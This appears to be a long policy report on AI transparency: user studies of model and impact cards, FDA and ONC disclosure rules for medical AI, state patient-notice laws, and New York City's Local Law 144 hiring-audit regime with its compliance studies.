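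1. *End-users come second.* The documents covered data and accuracy, while participants wanted to know how people would use the model, since that is where harm happens. One said that some community groups feared much more than inaccuracy: "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better."
2. *Companies show off their best models.* Participants expected companies to publish documents for polished, low-risk models and to keep quiet about troubled ones. Company lawyers have a reason to prefer this, because admitting that the company knows of a harm may create liability.
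3. *Too much depends on transparency.* Writing down a risk doesn't reduce it, and may make it seem normal. One participant read Microsoft's note on software that judges whether a text is positive or negative, and thought the stated limitations so serious that listing them was not enough.
4. *Companies pass responsibility to users.* The opening of the same kind of note stressed the choices that "system owners" make. Participants took this as Microsoft telling its customers that any harm would be their responsibility.

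Participants also asked for facts the documents rarely contained, such as who had defined the problem the model was meant to solve and how much the company paid the people who labelled its data. One noticed that Meta's card for the Instagram feed gave only some of the rules for choosing posts, and wanted the full list to see which might harm particular groups. Several wanted to see documents before models were finished, while criticism could still change the product.

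These are the informed opinions of a small group, 16 of whom were in the United States, and they do not measure how the documents affected anyone. Actual opinion may have been harsher than the study found, because the researchers worked at Microsoft and some people they approached refused on moral grounds to join a study that a technology company was paying for.

The second barrier has weakened for frontier models since 2023, because Anthropic and OpenAI now publish unflattering results about theirs. The other three barriers are still recognisable in frontier system cards and in SB 53, California's disclosure law.

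### Testing a shorter document

Length and jargon are easier to fix than a company's incentives. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, most of them at Nokia Bell Labs, designed a short card to replace or accompany the technical report on an AI system (*Impact Assessment Card*, 2025). They began with three focus groups, 12 people in all, who said what the card should contain and sketched their own versions. The card gives the system's purpose and its risk level under the EU AI Act at the top. It then lists the system's benefits, its risks and what the deployer does about them, the data the system uses, and a contact for reporting problems. A QR code links to the full report.

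The researchers then tested the card online with 235 people in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public, chosen to match the census by age, sex and race. They invented two supermarket systems, one that let customers pay by face scan and one that read number plates in the car park. Each participant read the card for one system and a longer report, with much the same content, for the other.

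After reading each document, participants wrote an email of 50 to 250 words. The experts advised an ethics committee on whether to adopt the system. Members of the public wrote to whoever had installed it, thanking them or asking them to remove it, and gave their reasons. This second task put participants in a position unusually close to that of the people a system affects, since shoppers and drivers do not choose a supermarket's cameras.

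| Report → card | Developers | Compliance experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of email (out of 5) | 2.17 → 3.53 | 2.31 → 3.59 | 1.91 → 2.92 |
| Average time | 7 min 40 s → 6 min 5 s | 9 min 55 s → 7 min 24 s | 6 min 34 s → 5 min 26 s |
| Usability (out of 100) | 59 → 67 | 58 → 69 | 49 → 63 |
| Preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

Everyone wrote better emails in less time with the card than with the report. Members of the public who had the card scored higher on average than compliance experts who had the report, although the two groups' tasks differed slightly. The public also gave more arguments per email with the card, an average of 2.34 against 1.57 with the report. One of them said that reading the report "felt like I needed higher education". A reader who struggles with a long document may therefore be able to make a reasonable case from a short one.

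But the study did not test comprehension directly. Two of the researchers, who did not know which document each writer had read, gave the emails credit for covering risks and the measures against them. The card lists these side by side in a table, so a participant could have scored well by copying a few entries without understanding them. To test comprehension directly, the researchers could have asked participants, for instance, what happens to a shopper's face scan after she pays, and what she should do if the system charges the wrong person.

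The experiment also did not measure how many shoppers would notice a card by the till, because the researchers paid people about $12 an hour and put the document in front of them. No supermarket received the emails, so the experiment did not test whether a good one would have changed anything. Both systems were also physically visible. The researchers drafted but did not test a sample card for software that helps allocate housing benefit, a system people may not know exists.

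A preference for the card is weak evidence of understanding because people can feel informed when they aren't. *Information That Matters* (2024) interviewed people who knew little about AI. They asked questions about two systems, heard the answers and decided whether to adopt each one. The explanations made them more confident, but they still had trouble finding the information they needed and judging how well they had understood it, and some tried to leave the understanding to somebody else. A company that surveyed its readers and found them more confident could wrongly conclude that its explanation had worked.

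Some participants in the card experiment worried about what a short document leaves out. One developer thought "there may be something missing in the big picture", and others preferred the report because it gave them more to argue with. Bogucka and colleagues suggest combining cards with reports rather than replacing reports.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents test results from one set of records in two views. Everyone first sees a summary, and a research view gives the methods and lists any missing details needed to repeat the test. People interviewed during the project were generally positive, and one said it saved a lot of time. Both views are limited to what the records contain, but this seems a sensible way to serve experts and beginners without writing two documents that may become inconsistent.

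### Choosing the audience first

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that before writing a report, a company should settle who will read it and what decision it should help them make. For example, investors decide where to put money, governments make and enforce rules, civil society organisations campaign on people's behalf, and researchers plan their safety work. Allison-Hope and Wallace doubt that one report can serve all four groups. They also mention individual users of AI applications, whose needs they consider very different again, but they don't mention people affected by other people's AI systems.

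Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. The nonprofit is also a client of Allison-Hope's. Its draft guidance for companies, *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), follows the same approach. The guidance, issued for testing in July, suggests what companies should say about AI in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. It covers how the board oversees AI, how AI affects the company's strategy, how the company manages risks and impacts, and which measures and targets the company uses.

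An annex rates how useful eight kinds of document are to six audiences: investors, stakeholders such as civil society and labour groups, regulators, business customers and developers, insurers, and safety researchers. It lists the last four as the primary readers of model and system cards, but has no separate column for people affected by AI. Two related publications from Partnership on AI name similar readers. *Companies Are Using AI More Than Ever*, which introduces a review of reporting by 50 large companies, calls for better information for investors, regulators and analysts. *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI*, which announces the draft, adds governments, insurers, civil society organisations and safety researchers to that list.

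Under the draft, companies should collect and report the views of affected communities. The draft also includes questions about companies' grievance procedures, how they provide a remedy, and what percentage of their revenue comes from high-risk uses, including employment decisions and access to essential services. A frontier developer that answered the revenue question honestly would supply some of what its system card leaves out about hiring and lending.

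Leaving individuals out of the annex's audience affects what companies disclose. The draft follows existing reporting standards, under which a fact is "material", and so belongs in a report, if omitting it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's primary users. Under the draft, companies should leave out everything else. An investor may need to know that a company earns a tenth of its revenue from hiring software, but has little use for a list of the employers that run it. That list would be material if job applicants were primary users. Leaving individuals out is still reasonable if the aim is better corporate reporting, since few rejected applicants would read a sustainability statement, and a trade union or a civil rights group could read it for them.

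## Medical AI in the United States: device clearance, software documentation and the patient

A patient in the United States has two protections that a job applicant lacks. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many medical AI products before companies can sell them, and patients usually encounter the software through a licensed clinician. Since January 2025, a federal rule has also required something close to a model card for many prediction tools in hospital record software, but that requirement ends on December 28, 2026.

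### One eye test, from developer to patient

LumineticsCore is software that checks people with diabetes for damage to the retina, the light-sensing layer at the back of the eye. Early damage often causes no symptoms but can lead to blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software determines whether the damage is more than mild. No specialist has to look at the photographs first. The clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist if the software finds more than mild damage, and otherwise repeats the test in a year. The FDA authorised the software in 2018 under its earlier name, IDx-DR, and IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts it among the landmark AI devices.

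| Who | What they learn about the software |
|---|---|
| Developer | Its training data, test results and known failures |
| FDA | What the developer submits, including the main clinical study |
| Anyone who looks online | The FDA's public summary and an entry in its list of AI devices |
| Clinic | The instructions for use, plus whatever it asks for before buying |
| Clinician | The result for each patient, and the instructions if they read them |
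| Patient | What the clinician passes on |

The patient mainly needs to know how far to trust her result. In the study behind the authorisation, which recruited 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics, the software caught 87.4 percent of those with more than mild damage and correctly cleared 89.5 percent of those without it. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, of whom 100 have more than mild damage. The software finds 87 of them and misses 13. It also refers about 95 of the 900 who don't have it. So fewer than half of the people it refers have the damage, while about 98 in 100 of those it clears don't. A patient can't work out these figures from the published accuracy rates alone, because they also depend on how common the damage is among the clinic's patients, so someone at the clinic would have to calculate them and tell her.

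### What the FDA checks and what it publishes

The FDA names three main routes to market in a bulletin about its list of AI devices. For a 510(k) clearance, the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale. The De Novo route, which LumineticsCore took, is for devices with low or moderate risk that have no suitable existing device to be compared with. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and requires the most evidence. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 510(k) clearances for 1,195 of the 1,247 listed devices, or 96 percent.

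For a 510(k), the company usually writes the public summary itself. The summary describes the device and its intended use, compares it with an older device, and outlines the tests that support the comparison. This suits the legal question of whether the two devices are similar enough, but a patient who reads that scan-reading software is equivalent to a 2019 product still doesn't know how often either one is wrong.

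The FDA's list of AI devices is easier to search but contains less. Each entry gives the decision date, submission number, device, company, medical specialty that led the review and product code. The list had 1,614 entries by September 2026, about three-quarters of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs. It doesn't show which hospitals use a device, so a patient has to know the product's name to use the list. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that introduces the list, recommends it to "digital health innovators" who want to understand the market and what the agency expects of them. The FDA warns in its bulletin that the list is not exhaustive.

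The summaries leave out much that doctors and patients might want to know. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined what companies had reported for 691 cleared devices. Study design was missing for 47 percent of devices, training sample size for more than half, and demographic representation for 95.5 percent. Only 195 devices had a documented safety assessment from before they went on sale. Companies reported data from a randomised trial for six devices and patient outcomes for three.

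A test missing from the public record may still have been done. A company may have tested its software on older patients and shown the FDA the results, but left them out of the public summary. For a patient or her doctor, the effect is much the same as if the test had never been done. But evidence on patient outcomes seems to be scarce even outside these summaries. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a review of devices authorised up to December 2025, found only three such devices even though it also searched the medical literature and followed links to registered trials.

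The FDA can reasonably argue that outcome trials take years, and that a program for measuring tumours on scans should be judged on its accuracy. This defence is fair for many devices but weaker for software that looks for disease in people without symptoms, because finding more disease does not always leave patients better off. In either case, "FDA cleared" means that the agency found the device comparable to an older one, and patients could easily take it to mean more.

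### A model card in the medical record

Hospital record software may warn staff that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, or is likely to be back in hospital within a month. Many of the prediction tools built into this software fall outside the FDA's device review, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, covered part of this gap through its certification programme for health record software. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all general hospitals outside the federal system and about three-quarters of office-based doctors use certified products, according to a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026) to the health department. ONC's HTI-1 rule, issued in January 2024, required developers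 of certified software to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied as part of the product.

The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) sorts the attributes into nine categories:

1. Details of the tool and its output
2. Its purpose
3. Uses that the developer cautions against
4. The data and other inputs that went into developing it
5. The process for making it fair
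6. External validation
7. Measures of performance
8. Ongoing maintenance
9. The schedule for updates

Most of these would fit in the 2018 model card template. The sections on maintenance and updates are a sensible addition, since a sepsis model can get worse as a hospital's patients and record-keeping change. Developers also had to say who funded the tool.

The attributes were available to people who used the record software, such as doctors, nurses and administrators, but HTI-1 did not require anyone to show them to patients. A patient who read them would still not have learned whether a tool had scored her, what the score was or whether a doctor had acted on it.

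An attribute could still protect a patient who never saw it. The California letter describes an algorithm, examined in a 2019 *Science* paper, that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm used health costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were and often failed to identify them for extra care. A card stating that the tool predicted costs would have given a hospital committee a reason to ask which patients had low costs and why.

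### How the requirement came to an end

In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove the source attributes and a related requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. It argued mainly that nobody seemed to be using the information. It had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened a source attribute since the start of 2025, and no evidence that the attributes had led any hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on its own patients.

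The evidence that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use source attributes is weaker than it sounds. ONC cites a letter from the software developers' trade association, sent in April 2025, less than four months after the attributes became available. The developers also bore the cost of the rule. If anyone counted how many people read the attributes, it was probably a developer or a hospital, and neither had to publish the figure.

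Another reason ONC gave was that it saw no sign of the benefits it had predicted, although one year is a short time to look for them. It had estimated that transparency would save up to $3 billion over ten years by getting hospitals to choose better sepsis models. The developers objected that technology companies outside the certification programme could sell similar tools without the same duties, which they called "simply unacceptable". ONC accepted that it lacked the authority to treat both groups alike. It also said the requirements discouraged innovation, and it cited a 2025 presidential order against rules that hold back American AI.

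California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, disputed each of these points in February 2026. His office had been asking hospitals since 2022 how they handled racial bias in the tools they bought. Many told him that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was fair, and that important details were "often shrouded behind proprietary walls". Some had removed race from the data without checking whether this reduced the bias. Bonta argued that ONC should improve the cards if they were hard to use. He also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90 percent of some 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important.

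Neither side produced a count of readers. The survey shows that people in the industry want transparency, but not that anyone reads the attributes. Bonta's inquiry is better evidence because it found hospitals that lacked the information the cards were supposed to supply. But the inquiry began more than two years before the cards appeared, and the letter doesn't report whether the hospitals were better informed afterwards.

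ONC issued the final rule, HTI-5, on October 26, 2026. It had proposed to drop 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) reported. The final rule dropped 14 and, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026), revised seven others. It also removed the source attributes, although Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments had opposed this. The health department expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion. The EHR Association (2026), the developers' trade body, was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations.

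Some commenters told ONC that it should have judged the cards by their value to the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, since doctors were never likely to study a tool's training data during a shift. From December 28, a hospital that wants the same information must ask for it in its contract. A large hospital chain can probably insist on this, but a rural clinic with only one possible supplier may have to accept whatever the supplier offers. Under the Affordable Care Act, hospitals must still make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, but ONC's rule will no longer require developers to help them.

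The Regulatory Review suggested keeping the attributes in machine-readable form, as part of a system that continuously monitors tools after hospitals start using them. This would address much of ONC's complaint, because software could check the entries and nobody would need to read them at the bedside.

A Medicare pilot called WISeR suggests that monitoring can uncover problems with AI-assisted decisions. Companies in the pilot use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance, and are paid partly from the savings on treatments they refuse. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the first three months the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of the six companies, over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The agency did not announce the demands, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, got the records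 by suing.

In Texas the software approved 62 percent of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved 22 of every 38, raising the overall approval rate to 84 percent. Many of these later approvals are to be expected if the companies set the software to approve only clear cases and pass everything else to a clinician, so the share that clinicians approved is not necessarily an error rate. But a patient waiting for an answer would have good reason to want that figure, and no list of source attributes would have contained it.

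### What the law requires clinicians to tell patients

As of May 2026, Congress had not passed any significant law on AI in health care (Holland & Knight, 2026), so a patient's right to know depends largely on where she lives. Informed consent law gives her an uncertain claim. Under the reasonable-patient test in *Canterbury v. Spence*, she could argue that a doctor must disclose a 13 percent chance that the software will miss her disease if she has it. But doctors rarely tell patients their own error rates, and it is hard to see why a court would make them disclose only the software's. Many states instead ask what a reasonable doctor would disclose, and that test is unlikely to require disclosure where few doctors mention the software.

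Texas comes closest to a general requirement to tell patients about AI. One law, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it generates and tell their patients they use it. A second, in force since January 2026, covers health services more widely. According to the Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use*, the provider must tell the patient or her representative by the day treatment begins, except in an emergency. The notice must be conspicuous and in plain language. A Texas clinic that used LumineticsCore would therefore have to tell the patient by the day of her test, while she could still ask for an eye specialist instead.

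California's law AB 3030 applies when a clinic or hospital uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical matters. According to Fenwick's *The New Regulatory Reality for AI in Healthcare*, the message must include a disclaimer saying that AI produced it and clear instructions for reaching a human clinician. The instructions give patients some recourse, which the Texas notice does not. The provider can omit both the disclaimer and the instructions if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. The law doesn't cover LumineticsCore because it classifies photographs and doesn't generate text. Ninan (2024), in *AI in Medicine*, describes another California law that limits how far health insurers can rely on AI to decide whether care is medically necessary.

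Illinois, Nevada and Utah have passed laws on AI in mental health, according to the American Medical Association. Many of the state laws it reviewed also deal with disclosure to patients.

The Texas notice does well on delivery and timing but poorly on content. It tells the patient that the clinic uses AI, but not how often the software is wrong or what she can do about it. It may also be too broad. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* warns that the law could affect virtually any AI system used in connection with health services. A clinic might respond with one general form that covers both the program that reads her scan and the program that types up the doctor's notes, and patients would sign it with the rest of their paperwork. Under a graded duty, the clinic could mention the typing program on its website, tell the patient about the scan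 reader in a sentence before the test, and give her the scan reader's error rates with the result.

It is less clear whether patients want more than this. Few of the end-users Smith and colleagues surveyed prioritized a document about how a chatbot was built. Those users were not patients in a clinic, but patients would probably not be much more interested in training data. A patient with a referral is more likely to ask whether the result could be wrong.

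### Leaving it to the clinician

Many doctors would say this conversation is their job. Patients rely on someone who is trained to judge the evidence, knows their history and can lose a licence for serious mistakes. Unlike a document, a doctor can also tell when a patient has misunderstood. California's exemption for messages that a clinician has reviewed rests on similar reasoning.

Clinicians have to know something about the software to inform patients about it, and there is little evidence that most do. ONC and the developers say that clinicians don't read the attributes. Nonalgorithmic opposes removing them but agrees that few clinicians read them at the bedside. Those who do may find little, because 95.5 percent of the devices Lin and colleagues examined had no demographic information on record. A doctor treating a Black patient often can't find out from these documents whether the developer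 tested the software on Black patients.

The hospital's buying committee, if it has one, may know more, but its members don't meet patients. A hospital could close this gap by giving clinicians two or three sentences about each tool to pass on to patients, covering what it looks for, how often it is wrong among that hospital's patients, and what to do if the result seems doubtful. Disclosure laws may encourage this. Writing for the Texas Medical Association, Pierce (2025) suggests in *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* that doctors prepare for the new duties by reviewing their AI systems, including how vendors use the data the tools collect.

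Medicine also has a safeguard that works even when the clinician knows nothing about the software. A patient referred by LumineticsCore sees a specialist, who examines her eyes and can overrule the result, so a false alarm means some worry and an appointment. The 13 people whom the software wrongly cleared get no such check until their next test a year later, unless someone at the clinic told them that a negative result can be wrong and which symptoms they should return for sooner.

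## New York City's hiring audits and notices to job applicants

New York City has tried to use audits and notices to protect job applicants, who, unlike patients, have no clinician to question the software's result. The New York City Council passed *Local Law 144* in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. The law made the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). Employers must publish the audit results and tell applicants that they use the software.

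### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, ranking or recommendation. It applies when an employer uses that output "to substantially assist or replace" human judgement in screening people for a job or promotion in the city. This includes early screening of CVs, even if a person makes the final decision. But the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that an employer needs no audit for software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply. The law therefore doesn't protect people whom such software passes over before they become applicants.

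The department narrowed the law further in its *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023). The law now covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two New York employers buy the same scoring software, one that gives the score the most weight needs an audit, while one that weighs it equally with work experience doesn't. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants can't see how the employer uses the score.

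An employer with a covered tool has four duties:

1. It must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before using it.
2. It must post a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website before using the tool. The summary gives the source of the data, how each group of applicants fared, and how many people were of unknown sex or race.
3. It must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and state which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.
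4. It must disclose what type of data the tool collects, where the data comes from and how long the employer keeps it, either on its website or within 30 days of a written request.

Auditors count as independent if they took no part in building or selling the tool, don't work for the employer or the vendor, and have no financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors. A vendor may arrange the audit of its own tool, but the employer is still responsible for making sure it was done.

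A first violation carries a penalty of up to $500, and later ones carry $500 to $1,500. The penalty schedule in the Rules of the City of New York sets $375 for the first violation, $1,350 for the second and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, though they found the law unclear on whether violations accumulate per system, per applicant or per job posting.

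The ten-day notice rule doesn't guarantee applicants ten days' warning. An employer can send the notice by mail or email or include it in the job advertisement, but it can also put one general statement on its careers page. Ten business days after posting that statement, it may use the tool for any job, regardless of when the job is advertised. An employer that posted its statement in 2023 can therefore score someone as soon as she applies today. If the employer relies on that statement alone, applicants who don't visit the careers page receive no notice.

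In a comment on the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the hospital group NYU Langone objected that waiting ten business days would prolong staff shortages. It reported 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year. The website option mostly avoids that delay. An automatic email to each applicant on applying would also cost the hospital very little and would at least reach her, but it would come too late for her to think it over if the software scored her the same day.

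Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for audits, so an employer whose audit shows a large gap between groups can keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but under the department's rule employers need not provide one. An employer can refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, gives the applicant a right to different treatment. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, therefore overstates the provision by describing it as a right to "opt out".

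### Calculating the impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares the tool's results for different groups. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor works out each group's selection rate, the share of its members who go forward, and divides it by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women, the group that the General Motors judges overlooked.

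A ratio of 0.8 matters because of the four-fifths rule, a guideline of the federal agencies that enforce employment law. If a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat that as evidence that the hiring practice harms the group. The guideline is a rule of thumb and does not settle whether an employer has broken the law.

The ratio can change a lot when applicants leave the demographic questions blank. Suppose the same tool also assessed 50 people of unrecorded sex, of whom 10 advanced. The auditor leaves them out and reports 0.8. The true figure depends on who they were:

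| The 50 people of unrecorded sex | Men who advance | Women who advance | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the audit | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 for women |
| All women | 50 of 100 | 50 of 150 | 0.67 for women |
| All men | 60 of 150 | 40 of 100 | 1.00 |
| The 10 who advanced were men, the other 40 women | 60 of 110 | 40 of 140 | 0.52 for women |
| The 10 who advanced were women, the other 40 men | 50 of 140 | 50 of 110 | 0.79 for men |

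The same published figure is therefore compatible with a serious disadvantage for women, equal treatment or a slight disadvantage for men. A reader of a real audit would know even less, because the rule makes employers report how many people were of unknown sex or race but not how many of them advanced. The department also forbids auditors to infer the missing data on sex or race, which prevents wrong guesses but leaves the data incomplete.

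Many tools give candidates a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide disparities among the highest scorers. If 100 men and 100 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25.

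Local Law 144 requires little of an employer whose audit finds a large disparity, as a worked example in the Rules of the City of New York shows. An imaginary employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and the calculation leaves out another 15 whose sex or race is unknown. Three-quarters of Hispanic men score above the median but only a quarter of Asian women do, a ratio of 0.33. The groups are small (16 men and 12 women), so chance could account for some of the gap. The employer would still meet its audit duty by posting the table, and the law would not require it to investigate the cause.

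The law firm Ogletree reported in 2026 that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main federal agency for discrimination at work, planned to rescind the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule, with final action scheduled for November 2026. The agency's agenda also includes rescinding the EEO-1 report, a form on which employers count their staff by sex and race. New York takes its audit categories from that form. If the guidelines are rescinded, the city could still require the same calculation, but readers would lose the official benchmark for judging the result.

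### A search by 155 students

Wright and colleagues tested whether a determined applicant could find the audits and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers and their LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked what the students found and asked the employers to correct any mistakes. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

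The students found the search slow and frustrating. They clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. Some employers had put the documents in a website's footer, others in a careers FAQ or a downloadable file. Privacy policies, diversity statements and pay audits made the right documents harder to identify. The researchers had told the students to record anything that might be relevant, and only 31 percent of the documents the students flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't cover its tool.

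Applicants who did find an audit report would have learned little from it. Most reports were tables with little explanation, and employers did not even have to explain that a lower ratio means a larger disadvantage. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports contained enough information to help someone decide whether to apply. Only three of the notices mentioned the types of data the tool used.

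About 95 percent of these employers had no visible audit, but the researchers argue that nobody can know how many of them were breaking the law. They call this problem "null compliance". An employer with no visible audit may not use a covered tool, may not know about the law, may have decided that its tool falls outside it, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it prefers not to publish, send its notices only by email or post, or have put the documents where the students didn't look. Only some of these would break the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

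The study's sample leans towards professional jobs because most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. But an applicant who finds nothing has the same problem as the researchers.

Even with a clear audit, an applicant could not see how the tool compares with a human recruiter. A commenter on the draft rule pointed out that traditional recruiters scan a CV for about ten seconds and keep no record of why they rejected it. This is a serious point in favour of software, and no law makes employers audit recruiters. An applicant who reads that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.75 may rightly wonder whether a person would be worse. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers also report on the alternative to the tool.

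### What 116 audits left out

The largest collection of these audits is in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, a team led by a researcher at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). They gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In hundreds of hours of work, they found 44 reports containing 116 audits, from 31 employers and vendors. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit. An industry report suggests that more than 98 percent of those companies use applicant tracking software, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

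In the earlier study, Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio that low in 53 percent of audits. The difference is smaller than it looks, because an audit can contain a dozen or more ratios and the second study counted any audit with at least one low ratio. All the low ratios involved race, or race and sex together, so an audit that only compared men with women overall would have missed them all.

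Missing data made even these results doubtful. In 83 percent of audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several audits, applicants with missing details far outnumbered those with complete ones. To estimate the possible effect, the researchers assumed that all the applicants with missing details belonged to one group and that anywhere from none to all of them had advanced. In the earlier example, the women's ratio could then be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Under these assumptions, 70 percent of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8.

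The researchers acknowledge that this is close to a worst case, since the people who leave a question blank are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share fell to 28 percent. Both figures show that a reported ratio of 0.85 or 0.9 can be poor evidence that a tool treats people equally, though they don't estimate how many tools are biased.

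Some audits had little connection with the employer that posted them. The city lets an auditor combine data from many employers that use the same tool. Several companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and many of the results were identical. Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample, but employers set different cut-off scores, so a fair average can hide one employer's poor results. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the company they were interested in.

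An auditor may use test data when there is too little data from real use, and about 16 percent of the reports used test data. One auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, and in another case the data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Readers can learn little from either audit about how the tool treats real people.

In 86 percent of audits, the researchers also could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it, and in 62 percent they could not find the type of job. Auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison, so more than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which the definition rules out. Employers often replaced an old audit with the new one at the same web address, so nobody could compare the two without a saved copy. Some companies nevertheless made broad claims based on these audits, including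 one vendor, which announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to a public register in a standard, machine-readable format and keep old versions available. This would help researchers most. Applicants might benefit too, since a reporter or a union could then compare employers and publish a readable summary. The ACLU team's tracker already does part of this, but only for employers that chose to post an audit.

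### Why an employer might keep its audit private

Wright and colleagues suspect that employers publish good results and hold back bad ones. Employers have a legal reason to do so, because posting a ratio below 0.8 gives evidence to the EEOC and to any rejected applicant who wants to sue, while posting nothing risks a penalty that the city rarely imposes. A lawyer could reasonably advise a client that breaking Local Law 144 is the cheaper choice. The researchers know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The employer did not answer their questions, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

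Interviews that Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues conducted with people in the audit industry for *Auditing Work* (2024) support this suspicion. Wright and colleagues report that interviewees said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The interviewees have a commercial interest in the subject, and no outsider can check their recollections against the unpublished audits. But their accounts would explain why so few of the ratios in the first study were low.

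Groves and colleagues also heard that auditors had trouble getting the data they needed. This is partly because the city regulates employers, while vendors usually hold the software and its records. Some auditors worried that the law left so much room for interpretation that a careless or dishonest employer could choose the most flattering data. An auditor who objects can refuse the work, but the employer can hire another.

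Advice to employers also often involves secrecy. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers conduct a "privileged review" of their existing audits, which generally means that an opponent in court could not demand to see the review. This is normal legal practice and may lead a company to fix a biased tool, but applicants rejected before the fix would probably never hear about the review.

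The law may still do some good even if nobody reads the audits. Wright and colleagues think its most likely benefit is to make employers measure their tools and ask whether they need them. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using covered tools for jobs in the city. Whether that helped applicants depends on how fairly its recruiters now choose among them.

### How the city enforces the law

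In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's office called the enforcement "ineffective". The city department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting.

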